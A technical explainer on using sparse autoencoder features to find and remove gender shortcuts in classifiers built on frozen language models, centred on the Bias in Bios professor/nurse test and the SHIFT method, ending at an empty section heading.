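# Using sparse autoencoder features to control what a classifier relies on

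## Classifiers on frozen representations and what sparse autoencoders add

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an internal vector of a larger model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People can often tell what a direction represents, such as female pronouns or words related to nursing. Researchers use SAEs to inspect classifiers built on large models and to stop those classifiers from relying on signals their developers don't want.

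A common test case is a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies, covering 28 occupations, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, used the title as the label, and kept the rest of the biography as the text to classify. They inferred each subject's gender from pronouns and recorded it as binary, which they acknowledged is a simplification. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) created a worst case from this dataset by training a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses.

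Write $y$ for the profession (0 for professor, 1 for nurse) and $g$ for the gender (0 for a man, 1 for a woman). In this training set $y = g$ for every biography, so for any classifier $f$ and any loss function $\ell$

$$\sum_{x} \ell(f(x), y) = \sum_{x} \ell(f(x), g).$$

A rule that sorts by profession and a rule that sorts by gender fit the data equally well, and more biographies of the same kind would not favour either one. The essay *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, by a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, calls two such classifiers behaviourally identical on the training distribution, meaning that they give the same output for every input there, possibly for different reasons. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) treats spurious correlations of this kind as a result of underspecified training data. Factors other than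 the labels, such as the architecture, the optimiser and the pretraining, then determine which rule the classifier learns.

Here, profession is the intended signal and gender the unintended one. Marks and colleagues constructed their training data, which they call the ambiguous set, so that the two correlate perfectly. They tested on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so that gender carries no information about profession. *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) points out that in the full dataset, professors are fairly evenly split between men and women, while nurses are not. Marks and colleagues defend the extreme case by arguing that some real tasks share its structure, such as those where each class comes from a different data source. They also cite a worry from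 AI safety that a model trained with human feedback may see only cases in which an overseer's approval and good behaviour predict the reward equally well.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. A classifier that sorted only by gender would score 50% for profession on the balanced set, because it would be right about every male professor and every female nurse. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately, would be zero. The classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, scored 61.9% when its outputs were compared with profession and 87.4% when they were compared with gender. Because the four groups are equal in size, these scores imply that it was about 99% accurate on male professors and female nurses and about 24% accurate on female professors and male nurses.

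### Probes on a frozen model

The classifier in this example is a small addition to a much larger language model, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and revises that vector in each layer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, took the vectors at the end of the second-to-last layer, averaged them over the biography and fitted a logistic regression to the average. The averaged vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a frozen representation because the language model's weights never change. The logistic regression is a linear probe. It learns one weight per dimension, $\mathbf{w}$, and a constant $c$, and predicts "nurse" when $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c$ is above zero.

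*Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that when developers moved to such representations, they lost a simple way to remove unwanted features. Older text classifiers used features that people had designed, such as weighted word counts, and a developer could remove any of them. In a language model's vector, information such as gender, or the name of the hospital in a medical record, is spread over many dimensions that each carry other information too, so there is no single column to remove.

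Most remedies for unintended signals need disambiguating labels, meaning labelled examples in which the intended and unintended signals predict different labels. Group DRO, the method of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), trains a network to do well on its worst group, and the developer has to specify the groups beforehand. It can't help with the ambiguous biographies, because two of the four groups are empty. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) needs only a few extra labels. It uses unlabelled data in which the correlation is incomplete to learn several different rules that all fit the training labels, then uses the extra labels to choose one. Its experiments use image and text benchmarks altered to make the correlation complete, a setting in which methods designed for milder correlations are expected to fail.

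SAEs let people use a different source of information, their own judgement of what a feature means and whether the classifier should use it for the task. It is debatable whether this removes the need for disambiguating data. A commenter on *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* objected that the SAEs and the interpretations of their features came from a broad text corpus that presumably includes female professors and male nurses. The essay's author replied that the features would probably be about as easy to interpret from the ambiguous biographies alone. With only those biographies, one could not rule out that a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but the author considered that interpretation far-fetched. The author conceded that such alternatives might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

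### The SAE decomposition

An SAE takes a vector $\mathbf{x}$ from the frozen model and, in the formulation of Marks and colleagues, splits it into a bias, a weighted sum of $m$ directions and a remainder:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a direction of length one in the model's space, fixed after training. The nonnegative number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this input. An SAE feature, which many papers call a latent, is the direction together with its activation. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for all inputs. The last term, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$, is the SAE error, the part of the vector that the features and the bias do not reproduce.

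The number of features, $m$, is much larger than the number of dimensions in $\mathbf{x}$: 64 times as large for the Pythia SAEs and 8 times for the ones that Marks and colleagues used with Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google. With so many directions to choose from, an SAE could rebuild a vector in countless ways, most of them meaningless. Training therefore has to reward using few. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues minimised

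$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction without the error term and $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of activations. The left-hand term punishes inaccuracy. The right-hand term charges for the total activation, which pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the price. After training on about two billion tokens, the SAEs for the vectors passed from layer to layer had on average between 54 and 108 features active at a time. Wu and colleagues enforce sparsity more directly with a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the $K$ most active features for each input.

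SAE features are useful because a model's own neurons can be hard to interpret. A neuron here is a single coordinate of the vector. Text contains far more concepts than a vector has coordinates, so each coordinate has to represent several, a property called polysemanticity. Marks and colleagues found an influential neuron in the biographies classifier that was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on tokens in sentences with capital letters or numbers. They could not decide whether it had more to do with gender or with profession. By contrast, one SAE feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and raised the model's probability for words such as "husband" and "née".

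In the same preprint, annotators rated how interpretable neurons and SAE features were, from 0 to 100. In the biographies task, the influential neurons had a mean rating of 36.0 and the influential SAE features had a mean of 81.5. SAE features picked at random had a mean of 52.8, so many are much less clear than the examples that papers print. The annotators were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and other readers might well agree less.

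A developer needs more than readable features. The SAE error, which nobody can read, accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the Pythia vectors. An SAE may also reconstruct its input well and still mix gender with profession in one feature. *Aligned Training* (2026) therefore treats reconstruction as a proxy and tests separately whether an SAE has put the unintended attribute into separate features that could be removed without harming the target concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) says that SAE features are often meaningful but describes the efficacy of SAEs as still debated.

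Substituting the decomposition into the probe's score shows where a developer can step in:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}) + c$$

Each feature contributes its activation multiplied by how strongly the probe's weights align with its direction. Deleting a feature (zero-ablation) sets $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Penalising a feature leaves the whole vector unchanged and adds a term to the training loss that discourages $\mathbf{w}$ from aligning with $\mathbf{v}_i$. Under either approach, gender information outside the chosen features can still reach the classifier through the error term or unflagged features. The equation is exact only for an SAE trained on the layer that the probe reads. When a feature is deleted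 in an earlier layer, the layers in between transform the effect, so its size has to be measured or estimated.

### Three goals and their measures

"Removing" gender from a classifier can mean at least three things: keeping the classifier accurate when the data shift, stopping it from using gender, or making gender impossible to recover from the representation. Papers often switch between these meanings, although each requires a different measurement.

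| Goal | Measurement | Ideal result on the balanced biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the data shift | Average and worst-group accuracy on data where the old correlation no longer holds | As high as for a classifier trained on balanced labels |
| No use of the attribute | Share of predictions that change when only the attribute changes; agreement of the predictions with the attribute | No changes; 50% agreement |
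| No recovery of the attribute | Leakage: accuracy of a newly trained probe that predicts the attribute from the edited representation | 50% |

A classifier can be highly accurate and still rely on gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an occupation classifier may use gender to separate similar jobs that differ in their gender balance, such as physician and surgeon. This would improve its accuracy on new data with the same imbalance. A balanced test set removes this advantage, so worst-group accuracy on such a set is more informative. However, a classifier can improve greatly on that measure and still rely somewhat on gender.

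To measure directly how much classifiers use gendered words, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from their test biographies, swapped "he" with "she" and other gendered words with their counterparts, and counted how many predictions changed. Predictions changed for 5.5% of biographies with a classifier based on word counts, 12.2% with one based on averaged word embeddings, and 4.6% with a recurrent neural network. The researchers note that the test only shows what the classifier would predict if an otherwise identical biography used the other gender's words, and that a person of the other gender might have written a different biography. Wu and colleagues make a related distinction between direct and indirect influence. For example, an employer can delete the gender field from an application and still have the name "Alice" on it.

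Fairness research often reports another quantity, the gap in true positive rates. For occupation $y$, with $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $Y$ the true occupation and $G$ the gender, it is

$$P[\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{female}, Y=y] - P[\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{male}, Y=y].$$

The word-count classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those correctly identified, so an employer who recruited with the classifier would have made the imbalance worse. The gap in identification rates measures unequal outcomes, which matter in their own right, but it is a poor test of whether a classifier uses gender. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network, the word "women" still received attention weight for occupations with little or no gap.

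Testing whether gender can still be recovered from the text is stricter than comparing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues also deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from what was left. They used 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so that guessing from the occupation could not help. The new classifiers reached 65.5% accuracy with word counts and 68.2% with the neural network, against 50% for chance. The occupation classifiers kept roughly their old accuracy on the scrubbed text and had smaller gaps between men and women. Scrubbing therefore improved outcomes but did not prevent classifiers from recovering gender.

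If gender cannot be recovered from a vector, no classifier whose only input is that vector can use it. A classifier may also make no use of gender when it is recoverable, because its output may not depend on the direction that encodes it. A linear probe may fail to recover gender where a more flexible network would succeed, so a failed recovery is evidence only about the kind of probe tried.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) illustrates the difference in a language model. Deleting selected SAE features in Gemma-2-9B reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions, while its accuracy at recognising demographics from names held up. This is a good result for a developer who wants to remove the stereotype and keep the knowledge, but it doesn't satisfy a promise that the attribute is unrecoverable. The choice of features also mattered. Selecting them by their estimated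 effect on the output worked for professions but increased the overall bias in tasks about education levels.

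## Finding the features a classifier should not use

Developers need a list of unwanted features before they can delete or penalise them. An SAE has tens of thousands of features, most of which are irrelevant to the task. The list depends on the layer the SAE reads, the text it learned from, how developers narrow down the features, and who judges those that remain.

### Choosing a layer

The simplest option is to use an SAE for the layer that supplies the probe's input. Wu and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and represented each text by the vector at its last token. They compared layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 on one task, predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. The middle layers worked best, and the team used layer 16 for all three of their tasks because the ordinary classifier was most accurate there. Choosing the layer this way is sensible for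 accuracy, but an SAE at another layer might separate the unwanted signal more cleanly.

Marks and colleagues instead placed SAEs throughout Pythia-70M. They trained one for the initial token vectors and three for each of the six layers: one for the attention output (which carries information between tokens), one for the output of the MLP (which processes each token separately), and one for the vector passed on to the next layer. Each SAE has 32,768 features, for a total of about 620,000. With SAEs in early layers, a developer can detect a pronoun before the model has mixed it with other information, but then has to estimate each feature's effect on the classifier.

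### The effect of one feature on a linear probe

At the probe's own layer, deleting feature $i$ takes exactly one term out of the probe's score $s(\mathbf{x})$, which therefore changes by

$$s\big(\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i\big) - s(\mathbf{x}) = -f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i).$$

Suppose a feature for female pronouns has an activation of 3 on a biography, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the probe's weights. Deleting the feature lowers the "nurse" score by 1.5. If the score was 1, it falls to -0.5 and the prediction changes to "professor". Deleting several features changes the score by the sum of their separate effects. When the probe reads an average over tokens, as in the biographies classifier, the feature's average activation over those tokens replaces $f_i(\mathbf{x})$.

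The ranking of features depends on how their effects are averaged over texts. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) distinguish a feature's average effect over the whole dataset from its average effect on the texts where it is active. For example, a feature for one hospital's name might be active in 1% of medical records and flip every prediction there. Its flip rate would be 100% over those records but only 1% over the whole dataset, so a ranking by the dataset average could easily put it below the cut-off for inspection.

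### Effects that pass through later layers

For a feature deeper in the network, Marks and colleagues use the indirect effect, a quantity from causal inference. Choose a measure $m$ of the classifier's behaviour, such as its loss on the training label, $-\log C(y \mid x)$, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The indirect effect of feature $i$ on input $x$ is the change in $m$ when one sets the feature to zero and lets the rest of the network run:

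$$\mathrm{IE}_i(x) = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x).$$

A positive value means that the loss rises without the feature, so the classifier was using it to get the training label right. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature on every text. A gradient gives an estimate for all features at once. By the chain rule, the derivative of $m$ with respect to a feature's activation is the gradient at that layer multiplied by the feature's direction, so

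$$\mathrm{IE}_i(x) \approx -f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot \mathbf{v}_i).$$

This method is called attribution patching. If $m$ is the score of a linear probe and the SAE reads the same layer as the probe, then $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m = \mathbf{w}$ and the estimate reduces to the exact formula above. The same calculation gives the effect of the SAE error, so a developer can see how much of the classifier's behaviour depends on the part of the vector that nobody can inspect.

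To get gradients for features, Marks and colleagues replace the vector in the running model with its SAE reconstruction plus the error, which is the original vector minus the reconstruction. If the software differentiated through both terms, the two reconstructions would cancel and every feature would appear to have no effect, so they treat the error as a constant when computing the gradients.

A gradient describes only small changes, whereas deleting a feature can be a large one. Take a biography that the classifier labels correctly with 99% confidence, and suppose a single feature supplies the whole score of about 4.6. Deleting it brings the confidence down to 50% and raises the loss by 0.68. The gradient at the original point is almost flat because the classifier is already so confident, and the estimate comes out at 0.05. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient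 at several points between zero and the feature's actual activation:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i(x) \approx -f_i(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\alpha f_i(\mathbf{x})}, \qquad \alpha \in \left\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right\}.$$

With $N = 10$, the number that Marks and colleagues used, the estimate in this example is 0.80, which is still off but close enough for the feature to rank where it should. This takes more computation, which grows with $N$ and with the depth of the network.

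Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences from a grammar task. Attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and in the vectors passed between early layers, where integrated gradients were much more accurate. They did not repeat the comparison on the biographies classifier, so the estimates' accuracy on that task is an extrapolation.

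For the biographies, they added up each feature's effects over all tokens, averaged over texts, and kept the features above a threshold. This left 67 features, few enough for one person to inspect. However, a high rank only shows that a feature helps to predict the training label. In the ambiguous set, gender predicts that label as well as profession does, so features for "she" and features for nursing both rank high, and a person or an automated method still has to tell them apart.

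### Who judges the features

| Selection | What it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the texts that activate each feature most | Training labels for the ranking; unlabelled text | Misreads what the texts have in common |
| A language model applies a written rubric | A rubric; unlabelled task text | Treats anything off-topic as unwanted |
| Ranking by effect on predicting the unintended label | Labels for the unintended signal, on data where it comes apart from the intended one | Flags features that also carry the intended signal |

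In the biographies test, the researchers themselves judged the 67 features. For each one, they looked at which passages and tokens in the Pile, a large public text collection, activated it most, and which tokens changed most in probability when they deleted it. Many of the features detected gendered pronouns or names. A few concerned profession, including one for nursing words such as "RN" and another for passages about science and academia. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant to the task and kept the other 12. They needed no gender labels or additional biographies to do this.

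People make systematic mistakes when they interpret features this way. When Marks and colleagues asked annotators to describe features, a common error was to name a topic, such as politics, and miss a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. The top-activating texts are also a biased sample. A feature that responds most strongly to "actress" may also respond weakly to theatre in general, which a reader who sees only the strongest cases will miss.

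Reading 67 features is feasible, but reading all 65,536 features of the SAE that Wu and colleagues trained is not. They wanted the list before training the classifier, so they could not narrow it down by the features' effects on a finished one. They gave the reading to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model from OpenAI:

1. For each feature, they collect the ten text spans that activate it most, each at most 32 tokens long.
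2. GPT-4o-mini summarises what the spans have in common, or answers "Cannot Tell" if it finds no pattern.
3. In a separate conversation, it checks whether the summary fits the spans.
4. It rates the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", following a rubric that the researchers adapted from earlier work on the task.

A feature counts as unintended if it has a clear meaning and its rating is anything other than "Yes". An appendix to the same paper gives a narrower rule, under which only features rated below "Probably" count. The two rules treat features rated "Probably" differently, so anyone reproducing the method would have to choose between them.

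GPT-4o-mini rated two features as relevant to toxicity detection: one active on requests for someone's home address and one active on plans for theft. It rated a feature for the word "According" as irrelevant. These verdicts are reasonable, but the published examples also show weaknesses. One feature's ten spans come from only three distinct texts: using Crazy Glue on "a chipped fing", "How do I paint fing", and "Can I save dried out". GPT-4o-mini summarised them as being about repairing items. The cut-off word is presumably "fingernail", so the feature more likely concerns nail care. The verdict of "No" is right either way, but the separate check accepted a summary that looks wrong.

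A mistake in the preference task could matter more. One feature's spans include a Japanese mayonnaise, the video game *Diablo II* and the *Goldberg Variations*. GPT-4o-mini described them as references to diverse cultural items and rated the feature relevant to helpfulness. The spans could equally share a grammatical pattern, the point in a sentence where a specific name or title follows. Marks and colleagues saw human annotators confuse topic with grammar in the same way. Wu and colleagues support GPT-4o-mini's judgements with examples of this kind but do not measure how often people would agree with those judgements.

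The criterion is also very broad, because it covers any feature whose meaning is irrelevant to the task, whether or not the feature misleads the classifier. The word "According" may be harmless, but it goes on the same list as a real shortcut. If a classifier improves after training against such a list, the cause could be the removal of a particular unintended signal or a general push towards on-topic features. The list can also become too long for a probe to avoid every feature on it. Vectors in Mistral-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so once the list contains 4,096 features with linearly independent directions, only a probe with all-zero weights can avoid them all. That number is less than a tenth of the SAE's features.

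The criterion is too lenient in other respects. Features without a clear meaning are never listed, whatever they encode. A relevance test also works poorly for sensitive attributes, which can be relevant to the task even when the classifier should not use them. In toxicity detection, a feature for mentions of an ethnic group could well be judged relevant to racism, even if the developer doesn't want the classifier to treat such mentions as a sign of toxicity. A developer with a fairness goal would need a rubric that names the attributes to exclude.

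Ranking features by the unintended label does not require interpreting them. One trains a probe with weights $\mathbf{u}$ to predict gender and ranks features by the average of $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$ or, in deeper layers, by their indirect effect on the probe. In a variant, Marks and colleagues kept the profession classifier and ranked its features by how much they contributed to its accuracy at predicting gender. Both methods need data that includes male nurses and female professors. On the ambiguous set, a gender probe would have the same training labels as the profession probe, so the ranking would include nursing features along with pronoun features.

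The developer also has to decide how many features to take from the top of the ranking. Marks and colleagues took 55, the same number they had picked by hand. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried every number from 1 to 200 and kept the one that gave the best profession accuracy on held-out data. Their procedure uses disambiguating labels for both signals, and a developer who has those labels could train a new classifier on them instead. Marks and colleagues therefore treat label-based selection as a reference point for what is achievable, and their hand-picked features matched its average accuracy.

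### Adapting the SAE to the task

Selection is limited to features that the SAE has learned. An SAE trained on general text may have few features for the distinctions that matter in a specialised task, and many of its features may never activate on that task's data. When Wu and colleagues ran their general-purpose SAE on the toxicity data, 29,498 of its 65,536 features were dead, meaning no text in the data activated them.

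They put these idle features to work by continuing to train the SAE on the task's own texts. At the start of each pass through the data, they identify the dead features. The active features reconstruct the vector $\mathbf{x}$ as usual, which leaves a residual $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. An added loss term then trains the dead features to reconstruct that residual:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{r} - \tilde{\mathbf{W}}\tilde{\mathbf{a}} \rVert_2.$$

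The columns of $\tilde{\mathbf{W}}$ are the directions of the dead features, and $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ contains their activations, of which only the 20 largest are used. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the main reconstruction loss dominates.

| Task | Dead features before | Dead features after | Normalised error before | Normalised error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 29,498 | 12,185 | 0.447 | 0.229 |
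| Reply preference | 27,796 | 15,860 | 0.505 | 0.345 |
| Disease diagnosis | 33,985 | 25,056 | 0.501 | 0.334 |

Always guessing the average vector would give a normalised error of 1. Before this fine-tuning, the SAE's reconstruction missed roughly half of the variation in the vectors. Afterwards, it still missed between 23% and 34%, compared with 1–15% for the Pythia SAEs. The missing variation could contain many unwanted signals that neither reading the features nor scoring them against a rubric would reveal.

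The better reconstruction helped the classifiers less than one might expect. Wu and colleagues compared their full method with a version that skipped fine-tuning, using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Halving the reconstruction error raised F1 on toxicity only from 49.5 to 50.4. F1 rose more on diagnosis, from 63.3 to 68.2, but the results varied by six to nine points between training runs. Fine-tuning clearly makes the SAE describe the data better, but it is less certain that it helps in choosing features.

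Muhamed and colleagues address the same problem with Specialized SAEs, which learn from a larger body of text related to the task. They search the model's pretraining corpus for documents similar to a small seed sample from the domain of interest. For the biographies, five examples were enough to retrieve eight million tokens from the Pile, on which they fine-tuned the SAEs in every layer. In tests on physics papers, retrieval with a neural network that compares meanings beat keyword search, especially on text in a different format from the seed. Training repeatedly on the seed sample helped on similar text but hurt on other formats, which suggests that the SAE had learned the documents' template as well as their content.

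They also tried a training objective that gives more weight to rare concepts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over $N$ examples, so frequent concepts dominate. The tilted loss is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,\mathcal{L}_j}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the SAE's loss on example $j$. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the loss on the worst example. SAEs trained with a large $t$ covered more rare terms, but their features were broader. That is useful for detecting a concept and less so for removing it precisely, and Muhamed and colleagues used the ordinary loss for the biographies.

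Deleting features from Muhamed and colleagues' Specialized SAEs gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for general SAEs. Some of this gain may come from how the features were chosen, because Muhamed and colleagues describe using gender labels, whereas the 76.0% is identical to the figure Marks and colleagues obtained with features picked by hand. Another experiment by Muhamed and colleagues gives stronger evidence. When they cut the general SAEs to an eighth of their features, so that many relevant ones were missing, worst-group accuracy was 48.6%. SAEs of the same reduced size reached 78.8% after fine-tuning on the retrieved text.

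Le Bail and colleagues' method, ClassifSAE, builds the classification task into the SAE's training. They train the SAE from scratch on the vectors of a model that already performs the task, together with a small classifier whose only input is a designated subset of the SAE's features. The classifier is trained to reproduce the model's predictions, which pushes the features that matter for the decision into that subset. They also penalize any feature active on more than 10% of the texts in a batch, because otherwise a few features become active on almost every text and highly correlated with one another.

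Le Bail and colleagues reduced each model's decisions to at most 20 features, few enough for a person to read in one sitting. Across seven language models and four datasets, replacing the model's vector with a reconstruction from these features left 96–98% of predictions unchanged on average. Deleting one feature flipped 10–18% of predictions on texts where it was active, compared with 2–16% for a standard SAE. The goal was to explain classifiers, and they did not test whether the features help remove an unintended signal. Their objective rewards any feature that predicts the model's decision, so if the model relies on gender, a gender feature should be among the 20, but the objective does not ensure that this feature will be separate from the profession features.

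### When one feature carries two signals

All of these selection methods assume that the unwanted signal has its own features. That assumption can fail when concepts are correlated in the SAE's training text. If the SAE has too few features to represent every concept separately, a feature for one concept tends to absorb part of any concept that correlates with it. Researchers call this feature hedging.

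A small model shows how it happens. Suppose each vector is $\mathbf{x} = n\,\mathbf{d}_n + g\,\mathbf{d}_g$, where $n$ is 1 for texts about nurses, $g$ is 1 for texts about women, and $\mathbf{d}_n$ and $\mathbf{d}_g$ are the directions for the two concepts. The SAE has room for only one feature, which is active with strength 1 on exactly the nurse texts. To minimise the squared error, the bias must equal the average vector of the other texts, and the feature's direction must supply the difference between the two averages:

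$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid n=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid n=0] = \mathbf{d}_n + (p_1 - p_0)\,\mathbf{d}_g.$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of women among the nurse texts, and $p_0$ is the share of women among the other texts. If the shares are equal, the feature represents nursing alone. If $p_1$ is 90% and $p_0$ is 50%, the feature's direction includes 0.4 of the gender direction, even though the feature is active only on nurses.

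In a larger SAE, a separate gender feature could take over that part if the training text contains enough cases where one concept appears without the other. This never happens in the ambiguous biographies, so extra features do not help. If $\mathbf{d}_n$ and $\mathbf{d}_g$ are perpendicular unit vectors, representing a female nurse with two features takes a total activation of 2. A single merged feature gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the sparsity penalty favours merging. This is a risk of adapting an SAE to the task's own data, as Wu and colleagues and Le Bail and colleagues do. Using text retrieved from a broad corpus reduces this risk, since it probably includes some male nurses.

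A merged feature is hard for any judge to handle correctly. Its top-activating texts are about nursing, so a person or a language model will call it relevant and keep it, along with some gender information. A ranking based on gender labels may flag it, but deleting it also removes information about nursing, and for male nurses it subtracts a female component that their vectors never contained. Comparing the feature's activation on male and female nurses can reveal the problem with only a few examples, though they have to be disambiguating ones. In SAEs like the one Wu and colleagues use, where the same directions read and rebuild the vector, a merged feature in this model will be more active on the women.

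## Deleting features: the SHIFT method and the biographies test

The most direct use of a list of unwanted features is to delete them. Marks and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts from a trained classifier and its labelled training data, and has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training labels, and keep the features with the largest effects.
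2. Read these features one at a time and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
3. Set the activations of the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same data, using the vectors that the edited model produces.

The features can come from any layer. A deletion in an early layer takes effect while the language model is still processing the biography, so every later layer works from edited vectors.

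The classifier learned its weights from complete vectors, so deleting features can damage it. Retraining lets it adapt, but the training labels are as ambiguous as before. If some gender information survives the deletion, it still matches the correct label in every training example, and the retrained classifier can use it. Marks and colleagues retrain only the linear probe, not the language model, so the model cannot learn new ways to represent what they deleted.

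In step 2, the person asks whether a feature helps to tell professors from nurses, not whether it concerns gender. So in principle, a developer can use SHIFT without suspecting any particular signal beforehand.

### Results for two language models

Marks and colleagues ran SHIFT on Pythia-70M and, in the conference version of their paper, also on Gemma-2-2B. They deleted 55 of the 67 influential features in Pythia. In Gemma, they judged 43 of the 46 influential features irrelevant and kept the other three. The only labels they used to find and judge these features were the professions in the ambiguous set.

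The only available SAE for Gemma's initial token vectors was an experimental one with 4,000 features, so the researchers did not use it. They also kept the features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of every text. Those features can have large effects, but nobody could interpret them.

The choice of layer makes the Gemma gain look larger than a developer should expect. For Pythia, the researchers chose the layer where the probe was most accurate on held-out ambiguous biographies, which a developer without disambiguating labels could also do. Many Gemma layers did equally well by that standard, so the researchers used the balanced set to choose the layer where the original classifier generalised worst, because it left the most room for improvement.

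| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features deleted | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
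| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

All figures are percentages on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the classifier's output agrees with the subject's gender, so the ideal is 50. The oracle is a probe trained on balanced data with correct profession labels. A skyline is a comparison that uses labels SHIFT does not have. The feature skyline deletes as many features as SHIFT does, but uses gender labels from the balanced set to pick them. The neuron skyline picks neurons the same way and replaces their values with averages.

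With retraining, SHIFT comes close to the oracle on both Pythia and Gemma, but deletion and retraining contribute different shares of the improvement on each model. In the preprint, which covers only Pythia, Marks and colleagues credit deletion with most of the improvement. On Gemma, deletion alone raises profession accuracy by only eight points, and retraining adds another 19.

The gender column helps explain the difference. Let $P$ be the profession accuracy and $G$ the agreement with gender. Because the four groups are equal in size, the classifier's accuracy is $P + (G - 50)$ on male professors and female nurses, who fit the training correlation, and $P - (G - 50)$ on female professors and male nurses, who don't. After deletion alone, the Gemma classifier therefore scores 77.5% on the people who fit and 74.5% on those who don't, a small enough gap that gender is no longer the main problem.

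Yet the worst group scores only 50.0%. Given the averages, this must be one of the two groups that don't fit, and the other must score about 99%. Deletion most likely pushed all the classifier's outputs towards one profession. The classifier would then be right about nearly everyone in that profession and wrong about nearly half of the people in the other, whatever their gender. Retraining can fix this just by adjusting the probe's constant, which would explain why it helps so much without bringing back much gender information.

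The retrained classifiers are still 4.0 points (Pythia) and 4.8 points (Gemma) more accurate on people who fit the old correlation than on people who don't. For the oracles, the gap is -1.2 points (Pythia) and 1.2 points (Gemma).

### The comparison methods

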